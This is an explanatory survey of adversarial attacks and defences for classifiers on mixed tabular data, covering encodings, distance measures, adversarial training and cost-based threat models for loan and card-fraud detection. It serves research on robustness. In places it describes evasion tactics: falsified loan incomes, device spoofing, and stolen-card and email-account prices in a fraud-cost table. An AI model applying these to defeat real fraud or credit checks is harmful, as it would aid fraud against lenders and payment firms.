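# Adversarial robustness of classifiers on tabular data with categorical, ordinal and numeric features

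## What are tabular data, and what does it mean to attack a classifier trained on them?

Tabular data are records arranged in rows and columns. Each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a card payment or a network connection, and each column holds one property of the case, called a feature. A classifier is a model that assigns each row to a class. Banks use classifiers to judge credit risk, payment firms to catch fraud, and network operators to detect intrusions. In all these settings, someone gains when the classifier errs, and that person can often influence what the row contains. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep classifying correctly when people deliberately alter its inputs.

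Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, define tabular data as data made up of categorical, ordinal and numeric features in any proportion. A single loan application can contain all three:

| Feature | Value | Type | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | numeric | applicant |
| Loan amount | 10,000 | numeric | applicant |
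| Loan-to-income ratio | 0.25 | numeric | lender, by calculation |
| Employment length | 1 to 4 years | ordinal | applicant |
| Housing status | rents | categorical | applicant |
| Email domain | gmail.com | categorical | applicant |

Differences between the values of a numeric feature are meaningful, so 41,000 is as far above 40,000 as 39,000 is below it. The values of an ordinal feature have an order but are not evenly spaced. For example, the lender might record employment length as under 1 year, 1 to 4 years, 5 to 9 years, or 10 years or more. The step from the first band to the second is not the same size as the step from the third to the fourth. The values of a categorical feature are only names, so renting is no nearer to owning a home than to living with one's parents.

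A feature's type is partly a modelling decision. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, lists loan grade as categorical, although grades are ordered from better to worse. The choice of type affects which changes an attack algorithm treats as small.

The ratio in the third line of the table is a different complication. The applicant cannot enter 0.25 directly; the lender calculates it, and it changes only when income or loan amount changes. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) encountered this problem in data from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, and treated the 19 features under the company's control as fixed. The paper also notes that a lender may add features internally that an applicant never sees.

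### How a row reaches a model

Most models compute with numbers on comparable scales, so each row has to be converted first. Numeric features are usually scaled. Min-max scaling, for instance, computes (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), with the minimum and maximum taken from the dataset. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000, an income of 40,000 becomes 0.2. Ordinal features commonly become integer codes, so the four employment bands become 0, 1, 2 and 3. These codes keep the order of the bands but also space them evenly, although the bands themselves have no such spacing.

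Integer codes distort categories more. Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, coded the network protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP as 1, 2 and 3, which places UDP halfway between the other two, although the protocols have no such order. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own position in a vector. If the order is rents, owns, lives with parents, the applicant, who rents, is coded as (1, 0, 0) and a homeowner as (0, 1, 0). Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, note that swapping one category for another always changes two positions. Their evaluation tool counts a one-hot group as invalid unless it has exactly one 1 and 0s everywhere else. A neural network can process a vector such as (0.6, 0.4, 0), but that vector corresponds to no housing status.

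An email domain feature can take thousands of values, which makes its one-hot vectors long and mostly zeros. An embedding replaces each one with a shorter vector. The model learns a matrix Q with one column per domain, and multiplying Q by the one-hot vector for "gmail.com" selects that domain's column. The rest of the network uses this column, perhaps a dozen numbers, to represent "gmail.com".

Decision trees need less encoding. A tree can split directly on whether income is below 35,000, and some tree libraries can also split on whether housing status belongs to a certain group of values. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) relied on this built-in handling in a large comparison of models. It gave nearly every model plain integer labels and used one-hot encoding only for a basic neural network, on columns with up to 50 categories. It also converted numeric columns with few distinct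 values into categorical ones. Two models trained on the same table may therefore receive quite different inputs. Many attack algorithms alter the encoded vector rather than the row that an applicant would change, and the altered vector may not correspond to any row.

Four families of model are in common use. Linear models, such as logistic regression, add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. Tree ensembles combine the predictions of many decision trees. They include random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which can be built with the libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Tabular neural networks, such as RealMLP and TabM, pass the encoded row through layers of learned weights. Tabular foundation models are pretrained and predict the labels of new rows from labelled rows supplied as context, without retraining. *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real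 Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026) lists TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 among the current ones.

Jiang and colleagues compared boosted trees, neural networks and an earlier version of TabPFN at default settings on 3,030 datasets (TabPFN on only 1,815 of them, because of its size limits) and found that no type of model dominated. This matters for robustness because, as Kireev and colleagues observe, methods for hardening models are mostly designed for neural networks, while much of the practical work on tabular data uses trees.

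### What an attack is

An evasion attack leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the row that it reads. Write f for the classifier, x for the original row, y for its true class, and P(x) for the set of rows that the attacker could submit in place of x. The attack searches for

x′ in P(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y.

Any such x′ is an adversarial example. The difficulty with tables lies in defining P(x). Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the most common definition, taken from work on images, in which P(x) contains every input within a small distance ε of x, called the perturbation budget. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, instead look for the least perceptible change that moves the prediction to a chosen class, and require the altered row to belong to a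 set of valid, coherent rows.

The definition also assumes that y remains the correct label after the row is changed. Suppose that the applicant in the example will default, and that the classifier would correctly reject the application. The applicant then falsely claims an income of 50,000, the lender's ratio falls to 0.20, and the classifier approves. The false claim does not change the applicant's ability to repay, so the new row is an adversarial example. If the applicant had instead found a job that pays 50,000, the approval might be correct.

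A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers to queries. Gray-box attacks fall between the two; the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its learned weights. Researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case, even though few loan applicants, for example, have a copy of the bank's model.

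Black-box attacks differ in how much of the model's output the attacker can see. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence, such as a 43% estimated chance of default, and can tell whether a small change helped. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only "approve" or "reject", and so learns nothing from a change until the decision flips. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, perhaps on public lending data, finds adversarial examples for it, and submits those to the real model. This often works because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. According to NIST, recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service, but not to a lender who would notice the tenth application from the same person. Of the 61 attacks on tabular models in the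 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 gray-box.

### The image recipe: norms, PGD and adversarial training

The standard tools for attack and defence come from image classification, where every input is a grid of colour values on the same scale, so an lp norm can measure the size of a change. For a change of (3, −4, 0) to three values, the l0 norm is the number of changed coordinates, 2; the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7; the l2 norm is the straight-line length, 5; and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 4. A common budget for images is 8/255 in l-infinity, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, a change people hardly notice. No single budget has a comparable meaning when one coordinate is an income and another is part of the encoding of a housing status.

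With the budget fixed, the attacker wants the change that does the most harm. For this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights θ gets further from the right answer y. The gradient of L with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD repeats the update

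xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each value, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest point of the permitted set. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, each step is 2 and the budget is 8. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, four steps take the value to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step as large as the budget.

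Projected gradient descent (PGD) requires a useful gradient and features whose intermediate values are meaningful. A neural network trained on images meets both requirements. A tree ensemble has no useful gradient because its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Categorical features also have no intermediate values between their categories.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look instead for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

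minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Each round of training runs PGD on a batch of examples, then updates the weights using the altered versions and their original labels. Against the strongest attacks tested, the resulting models kept 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has since risen. In the *VanillaBench* comparison (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust model reaches 75.28% under attack at a budget of 8/255, and 93.6% on unaltered images.

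Even where the defence works best, it lowers accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. That 93.6% is 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary model. The 98 robust models for the same task average 12 points below the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points below ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture. If a bank's model lost that much accuracy, it would misjudge more honest applications.

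### Measuring success and robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after an attack has tried to alter them. Attack success rate is roughly the share of attempts that fool the classifier, but the imprecision of this definition causes problems.

If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 loan applications right, its clean accuracy is 80%. If an attack then tries to change all 800 into errors and succeeds on 600, its success rate is 75%. The classifier is still right on 200 of the 1,000 applications, so its robust accuracy is 20%. The success rate and robust accuracy do not add up to one because the 200 applications that the classifier got wrong before the attack lower its robust accuracy but do not count as attack successes. If both are measured only on the 800, robust accuracy is 25% and they do add up to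 one. Dyrmishi and colleagues state that this holds when the attack starts only from inputs that the classifier first got right.

Papers define an attack's success rate differently. Ballet and colleagues count every prediction that changes and divide by all rows, which would give this same attack a success rate of 60%. Silva and colleagues call the share of changed predictions the misclassification rate, and keep "attack success rate" for targeted attacks that push a row into a chosen class. Simonetto and colleagues attack only correctly classified rows from the class that matters, such as loans that deserve rejection, and count an altered row as a failed attack if it breaks a rule of the domain. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare without checking which rows each paper includes and what it counts as a success.

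Another weakness of robust accuracy is that it depends on the attack used to measure it. A stronger attack may find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed, so a measured value is only an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

### How the subject began

Evasion attacks predate deep learning. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004, and gradient-based attacks followed in 2013. Work on tabular inputs started in network security. In 2018, Lin and colleagues attacked intrusion detectors with a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network altered records of malicious traffic, while the other learned to imitate the detector using only its classifications. The attack reduced detection rates to nearly zero for several types of detector.

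Each record had 41 features, 9 of them discrete. To keep the malicious traffic working, the attack did not change the features that each type of intrusion depends on. These happened to include every discrete feature with more than two values, such as protocol type, so the attack changed only numeric and yes-or-no features and did not require choosing between named categories.

Ballet and colleagues framed the problem for tabular data in general a year later, using the example of a loan applicant who enters false information. Their attack, LowProFool, follows the gradient but penalises changes to the features an expert would check first. They estimated which features those were from each feature's correlation with the outcome. LowProFool fooled a neural network about 95% of the time on three credit datasets and 86% of the time on a fourth. DeepFool, an attack designed for images, almost always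 succeeded but made larger changes to the features an expert would check.

These results apply to fewer kinds of features than the paper's title suggests, because Ballet and colleagues dropped all unordered categorical features before the experiments and treated discrete features as continuous. In the loan application above, this would remove housing status and email domain, and an attack could set employment length to a value between two bands.

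## Why do standard distance measures fail on mixed features?

Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categorical features because their measure of change applies only to continuous numbers. A researcher who keeps these features must first encode them as numbers, and the size of a change then depends on the encoding.

### Encoded categories

If the loan applicant falsely claims to own a home, the one-hot encoding of their housing status changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), a difference of (−1, 1, 0). This difference has an l1 norm of 2, an l2 norm of √2 (about 1.41) and an l-infinity norm of 1. All three norms are the same if the applicant claims to live with parents instead, or switches between any two of several thousand email domains.

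The attacker therefore needs an l2 budget of at least 1.41 to change a category, and that budget allows a change to any other category. The same budget also has to limit the numeric features, and no single value suits both. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 and are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an l2 budget of 0.1 lets the applicant misstate income by 20,000 but does not allow a new email address. A budget of 1.41 allows the new address, but also allows any income in the dataset. In l-infinity, changing a category requires a budget of at least 1, which lets every scaled feature take any value in its range at the same time.

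Integer codes impose an arbitrary order on categories, so subtracting one code from another makes little sense, as Wilson and Martinez (1997) noted in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*. If 5,000 email domains are numbered alphabetically and the codes are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker replace gmail.com only with one of the about 500 domains before it or the about 500 after it.

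Standardising each column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, puts rare categories far from the others. If a share p of the rows belongs to a category, the standard deviation of its one-hot column is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a category containing half the rows, so moving a row into it changes the standardised column by 1/0.5 = 2 units. For a category containing 1% of the rows, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the change is about 10 units.

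Suppose half of all applicants rent, 49% own and 1% live with parents. If the one-hot columns are standardized, switching from renting to owning is an l2 change of 2.8, and switching from renting to living with parents is one of 10.2. If incomes have a standard deviation of 25,000, the second switch counts as much as changing income by about 255,000, which is more than the full range of incomes in the dataset. Yet a category's rarity has little to do with how hard it is to claim. For example, almost nobody shares an applicant's private email domain, but registering one is cheap.

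### Numeric and ordinal features

Each numeric feature has a meaningful distance, but these distances are hard to combine. Wilson and Martinez point out that a feature running from 1 to 1,000 will usually outweigh one running from 1 to 10. Scaling removes the dependence on units, but makes distance depend on the other rows in the dataset. If incomes range from 0 to 200,000, a budget of 0.05 after min-max scaling allows a change of 10,000. Adding one applicant with an income of 2,000,000 raises the allowed change to 100,000.

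The shape of a feature's distribution matters too. van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated features of four shapes, scaled each in three ways, and measured the average distance between two randomly chosen values. With samples of 500, they found:

| Distribution | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by range | Divided by interquartile range |
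|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Uniform | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Skewed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two peaks | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

When each feature is divided by its full range, a budget of 0.1 exceeds the average gap between two rows on the skewed feature but is only about a fifth of the average gap on the two-peaked one. Dividing by the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the values, reverses this, so the budget covers a larger share of the average gap on the two-peaked feature. Incomes and loan amounts are usually skewed, so the choice of divisor can determine which features an attack is free to change. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the most even results, though skewed features still add less to the distance.

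Integer codes space the values of an ordinal feature evenly, which hides differences in effort. When the four employment codes are scaled to between 0 and 1, each step is a third of the range. Yet an applicant with eleven months in a job needs one more month to reach the second band, while one who has just entered the third band needs five years to reach the fourth. As with categories, there is also a threshold, since no change of band is possible with a budget below 0.33.

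Finally, an lp norm does not account for relations between features. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, found a correlation of 0.62 between credit amount and repayment period in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which means that larger loans tend to run longer. Yet for changes of a given size, an lp norm gives the same distance whether the amount rises and the period falls or both rise.

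### Counting changed features

Hamming distance avoids the encoding problem by counting how many features differ between two rows. It resembles the l0 norm, but on one-hot vectors l0 counts a single change of category as two changed coordinates. The Hamming count can have a clear practical meaning. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that in spam filtering it often equals the number of words the spammer has modified.

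The number of changed features is less meaningful in a loan application. Raising the claimed income by 1 and raising it by 160,000 both count as one change, or two if the count includes the lender's ratio. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature differs, but the applicant is now a greater risk, and a rejection would probably be correct.

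### Distances built for mixed data

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed distances for mixed data long before anyone attacked tabular classifiers, mainly to group similar rows or to find a row's nearest neighbours. The best known is Gower distance, from 1971. It is a weighted average of one difference per feature:

G(x, x′) = Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

For a numeric feature, dⱼ is the absolute difference divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, dⱼ is 0 if the values match and 1 otherwise. Researchers often set every weight wⱼ to 1, as in *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024). Podani extended the measure to ordinal features in 1999, according to *Mixed-type Distance Shrinkage and Selection for Clustering via Kernel Metric Learning* (2023). A simple ordinal version divides the difference in rank by the largest possible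 difference.

Wilson and Martinez define the Heterogeneous Euclidean-Overlap Metric, or HEOM, from the same per-feature differences, but square them, add them and take the square root. Their own proposal, the Heterogeneous Value Difference Metric, or HVDM, also combines features in this way but measures each one differently. For a numeric feature with standard deviation σ, the difference is |x − x′| / 4σ. For two categories a and b, it is

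√( Σ_c ( P(c | a) − P(c | b) )² ),

where P(c | a) is the share of training rows in category a that belong to class c. Two categories are close if their rows have similar outcomes.

The table below shows the Gower distance and HVDM for false claims by the loan applicant, with l2 for comparison. We assume that the loan-to-income ratio runs from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.125, and that the employment codes have a standard deviation of 1. We also assume default rates of 20% for renters, 10% for owners and 21% for people living with their parents, and equal rates for the two email domains. Changing the income also changes the ratio.

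| False claim | l2, scaled and one-hot | Gower, equal weights | HVDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| Income of 200,000 | 0.82 | 0.167 | 1.65 |
| Employment one band longer | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.25 |
| Owns a home | 1.41 | 0.167 | 0.14 |
| Lives with parents | 1.41 | 0.167 | 0.01 |
| outlook.com instead of gmail.com | 1.41 | 0.167 | 0 |

HEOM would give the same values as l2, except that each change of category would count as 1 instead of 1.41.

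Under Gower distance, a new email address is as large a change as claiming the highest income in the dataset. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) found in simulations that Gower distance tends to give categorical features much more weight than continuous ones. With the housing shares above, two random applicants differ in housing status 51% of the time, so the feature contributes 0.51 on average. A skewed income contributes only about 0.09, based on figures from van de Velden and colleagues.

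One remedy is to divide each feature's difference by its average over pairs of rows, so that all features contribute equally on average. This suits data exploration, but it again gives rare categories too much weight. If 1% of applicants answer yes to some question, two random applicants differ on it about 2% of the time, so its weight is about 50. Falsely answering yes then adds about 50 to the distance, while each feature adds 1 on average.

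HVDM does distinguish between categories, which helps classification. Wilson and Martinez tested it with a classifier that gives each row the class of its nearest neighbour. On 35 datasets with categorical features, average accuracy was 83.4% with HVDM, 80.1% with HEOM, and 79.4% with ordinary Euclidean distance on integer codes.

When HVDM is used to limit an attacker, it assigns a large distance to a change into a category with a much better repayment record. Such changes are the most likely to help the applicant, and their distance is large however easy they are to claim. HVDM is also unreliable for rare categories. If only one past applicant used a certain email domain and that applicant defaulted, the domain's default rate is 100%, and its distance from a domain with a 20% rate is 1.13.

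Unlike these measures, Mahalanobis distance accounts for relations between features. For a change δ, it is √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. In German Credit, the credit amount and repayment period have a correlation of 0.62. After standardising both, raising each by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.11, while raising the amount and lowering the period by one standard deviation each gives 2.29. The l2 norm is 1.41 in both cases.

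Mahalanobis distance works less well on categories. The columns of a one-hot group always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix has no inverse until one column is removed. Once it is removed, the distance between two categories of a housing feature, taken alone, is √(1/p + 1/q), where p and q are the categories' shares. Switching from renting to living with parents gives a distance of 10.1, almost the same as after standardising. Van de Velden and colleagues use a related method for numeric features only. They find it appealing in theory to also cover relations between numeric and categorical features, but consider such a distance hard to define.

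### Weighting the features

Another repair keeps the lp norm but multiplies each feature's change by a weight before taking the norm. LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, works this way. In their illustration, a loan applicant alters the number of pets instead of the salary. The attack lowers the sum

L(x + r, t) + λ ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where r is the change, t is the class that the attacker wants, and v ⊙ r multiplies each feature's change by its weight. The first term falls as the model moves towards class t, and λ sets how heavily the second term penalises visible changes. *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes the weights, which are absolute correlations with the outcome, as computed for numerical features. An unordered category has no such correlation unless someone first assigns it numbers.

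After each step, LowProFool clips every feature to the range seen in the data. It returns the version with the smallest weighted norm among those that fool the model. Ballet and colleagues ran it on 250 test rows from each of four credit datasets. On German Credit, LowProFool's average weighted norm was 0.039, compared with 0.076 for the image attack DeepFool. Its unweighted change was larger, at 0.344 compared with 0.21.

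Part of this advantage is by design, because LowProFool minimises the same quantity that the comparison measures. On the Australian Credit dataset, its average weighted change was about four times the distance from a row to its nearest real neighbour, so the altered row typically resembled the original less than another applicant's row did. A later comparison, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), scored five attacks on four properties related to how noticeable a change is. Among the three attacks without a fixed budget, LowProFool did worst overall. It also made larger changes than the other two to features whose values normally vary little.

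Erdemir and colleagues used weights for defence. They ran adversarial training with the usual constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε replaced by ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the permitted region in different directions. They tried several versions of Ω:

- Two versions set a separate limit for each feature according to its importance, measured either by correlation with the outcome or by Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs.
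- Two used Mahalanobis distance, with the covariance taken from all training rows or only from the class that the attacker wants to imitate.
- For malware, another version allowed changes only to the features that known attacks affect.

Erdemir and colleagues used importance weights to allow larger changes to important features, whereas LowProFool uses them to penalise such changes. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. An attacker who fears an expert reviewer avoids important features, but a defender also has to prepare for an attacker who changes whatever moves the model's score most. A feature's importance alone therefore does not determine how much change to permit.

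The comparison covered malware detection, credit risk and spam accounts on Twitter, and matched the average l2 size of the training changes across methods. The gains varied widely:

- On German Credit, an ordinary network correctly classified 60% of 155 adversarial examples made with LowProFool. At each size of training change, the best reshaped version beat standard adversarial training by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points. At the largest size, the figures were 71.3% and 70.6%.
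- On spam, an ordinary network caught 17.5% of the adversarial examples. At a training size of 0.3, standard adversarial training raised this to 58.3%, and the reshaped versions to between 65.0% and 69.4%. At 0.7 the advantage had almost vanished, and one reshaped version did slightly worse than the standard method.
- On Windows malware, at the largest training size, standard adversarial training stopped 88.4% of attacks and the four versions based on data statistics stopped 88.6% to 89.7%. The version restricted to features that the attacks could affect stopped 95.8%.

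The malware result suggests that knowing what an attacker can change matters more than a better description of how the data vary. The credit result is weak evidence either way, because every model had clean accuracy below 70% on German Credit. Approving everyone would be right 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. Erdemir and colleagues also dropped the unordered categories from this dataset and treated the remaining 12 features as continuous, and the spam data had only numeric features, so neither experiment tests a change from one named category to another.

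They also computed certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change to a given input alters the prediction. For the same spam model, they certified 35% of inputs with the standard region and 80% with a Mahalanobis region. The two regions contain different changes, so the higher figure does not by itself mean that the model is safer against a real spammer.

### What a small distance is supposed to guarantee

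Lp norms are an imperfect measure of similarity even for images. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether images that look alike are always close in Lp distance (necessity) and whether images that are close always look alike (sufficiency).

Two images can look alike without a small distance between their pixel values, because a slight shift or rotation changes nearly every value but leaves the picture recognisable. In two cited examples, at least 3,010 of 3,072 values changed.

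To test whether a small distance is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Some participants labelled original images, some labelled ordinary adversarial examples, and some labelled images altered to mislead people as well as the model, at a similar distance from the originals. The shares of correct labels were:

| Norm and images | Size of change | Original | Ordinary adversarial | Altered to mislead people too |
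|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, handwritten digits | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, colour photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, colour photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A researcher could turn one digit into another by editing a few well-chosen pixels by hand. The studies covered only two image datasets, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller perturbation budgets might rule out such changes, but might also rule out successful attacks.

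The perceptual part of this argument does not apply to a table that only a program reads. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) ask whether raising a card payment from $200 to $201 or switching the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, and find no clear answer. They add that the question may not matter, since a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector has succeeded even if the change is visible.

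A distance budget stands in for some other condition, and on tabular data, as on images, one can ask whether a small distance is necessary or sufficient for that condition. For images, the condition is that people see the same thing. For a loan application, it might be that the applicant can make the change and that the correct decision stays the same. A small distance is not necessary for this, because a new email address is a large change under l2 and Gower distance but is easy to obtain and does not affect the ability to repay. A small distance is also not sufficient. If the lender calculates a ratio from income and loan amount, changing only that ratio from 0.25 to 0.24 is a tiny change under most of these measures, but the applicant cannot make it, and the ratio would no longer match the other two values.

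Every distance in this section also treats a change and its reverse as equal in size. Claiming 10,000 more income counts the same as claiming 10,000 less, and moving into a rare category counts the same as moving out of it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso note that an increase may cost an attacker more than a decrease, and propose limiting the attacker by cost instead of distance.

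## What should limit the attacker, if not distance?

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso limit the attacker by money. Changing a row x into x′ costs c(x, x′), which is zero only if nothing changes, and a row that fools the classifier earns the attacker g(x′). Researchers described attackers by their costs as early as 2005, but most switched to lp norms after the discovery of adversarial examples for images.

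### Budgets and profits

A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε and looks for a valid row x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A utility-bounded attacker instead demands a profit of at least τ from each row:

f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If altering the row does not affect the gain, the second condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so each row has its own budget. Suppose a fraudster wants to get two payments, of $15 and $200, past a detector, and would have to buy a $20 card of another type for each. A cost-bounded attacker with $30 per payment would buy the card both times and lose $5 on the smaller payment. A utility-bounded attacker who must at least break even (τ = 0) would buy it only for the $200 payment.

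Both attackers can test rows on the classifier for free and pay only for one that works. A fraudster who had to buy the $20 card first, with a 10% chance that the $200 payment goes through, would only break even on average. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso suggest accounting for such risks by subtracting the expected loss from the gain.

### Prices for individual changes

For categorical features, Kireev and colleagues put the prices in a cost matrix, one for each feature. The entry in row j and column k is the cost of changing value j to value k. It is zero on the diagonal and infinite where a change is impossible. The total cost of an altered row is the sum over its features:

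c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

They estimated these prices for IEEE-CIS, a dataset of about 600,000 card transactions:

| New value | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Another device type | $0.10 | software that changes what the device reports |
| hotmail.com or yahoo.com address | $0.12 | online shops that sell accounts |
| earthlink.net address | $50 | cheapest service from the internet provider |
| rr.com address | impossible | closed to new users |
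| Visa or Mastercard | $20 | stolen cards on darknet markets |
| Discover or American Express | $25 | stolen cards on darknet markets |

If the price depends only on the address that the fraudster acquires, the cost matrix for three of the email domains is:

| From | To yahoo.com | To earthlink.net | To rr.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| yahoo.com | 0 | 50 | ∞ |
| earthlink.net | 0.12 | 0 | ∞ |
| rr.com | 0.12 | 50 | 0 |

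A weighted l1 norm on one-hot vectors can express the same costs, with the matrix row for the current category as the weights. A fraudster with a yahoo.com address has the weights (0, 50, ∞). Switching to earthlink.net changes the first two positions of the one-hot vector by 1 each, so the weighted sum is 0 × 1 + 50 × 1 = 50. Starting from earthlink.net, the weights are (0.12, 0, ∞), and the reverse switch costs 0.12. The norm can represent asymmetric costs because the weights depend on the starting value. To avoid numerical problems, Kireev and colleagues capped all prices at $10,000, far above any budget they tested.

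A fraudulent payment might come from a mobile device, with a yahoo.com address and a Visa card. If we consider only the values in the price table and two device types, a fraudster with a budget of $1 can report a desktop computer, use a hotmail.com address, or do both, which gives three altered rows. With $30, the fraudster can also switch to any of the other three card brands, which gives 15 altered rows, the most expensive costing $25.22. An earthlink.net address exceeds both budgets, so the detector can safely treat it as a sign of a genuine payment. The l2 norm, by contrast, would assign the same distance to each of these single changes.

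The cost of changing a numeric feature can also depend on the direction of the change. In a dataset of bank account applications, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker raise the number of email addresses linked to a device for $0.10 but never lower it, because the applicant cannot delete the bank's records.

Nor does the price have to be proportional to the change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso model credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit record shares it for a fee. They assume that each purchase costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the buyer's score x and the maximum of 1, so reaching a score of x′ costs

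10,000 × log₂( (1 − x) / (1 − x′) ).

Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as moving from 0.9 to 0.95.

### Training against an attacker with a budget

The matching defence is adversarial training with the norm replaced by a cost:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

ε(x) is the same for every row if the attacker is cost-bounded. If the attacker is utility-bounded, ε(x) is g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative, so training concentrates on the rows worth most to the attacker. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso use projected gradient descent by letting one-hot values become fractions and setting the cost of every category change to that of the cheapest change for that feature, so the attacker in training can do at least as much as the real one.

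They first attacked undefended models, using a search that weighs the cost of each change against its effect on the classifier's score. The table gives average success rates for logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. TwitterBot is a set of about 3,400 Twitter accounts, and the task is to detect bots. The gain is an account's number of followers.

| Limit on the attacker | IEEE-CIS | TwitterBot |
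|---|---|---|
| Lower budget ($10 and $1,000) | 45% | 80% |
| Higher budget ($30 and $10,000) | 57% | 85% |
| Must at least break even | 56% | 22% |
| No limit | 68% | 87% |

On TwitterBot, most attacks that succeed with no limit would lose money. On IEEE-CIS, requiring attacks to break even rules out far fewer of them, and a successful attack on TabNet earned $125 on average.

A defender could also remove every feature that the attacker can change. On TwitterBot, this lowers accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more sophisticated defence could gain little. The loss is larger on IEEE-CIS (from 75.5% to 68.5%) and HomeCredit (from 68.0% to 55.6%), a set of about 300,000 loan applications, so Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso tested adversarial training on those two.

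Training worked well when it assumed the right kind of attacker. After cost-bounded training, cost-bounded attackers made substantial profits only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. On HomeCredit, training against attackers who demand a profit of 1 million reduced the attack success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

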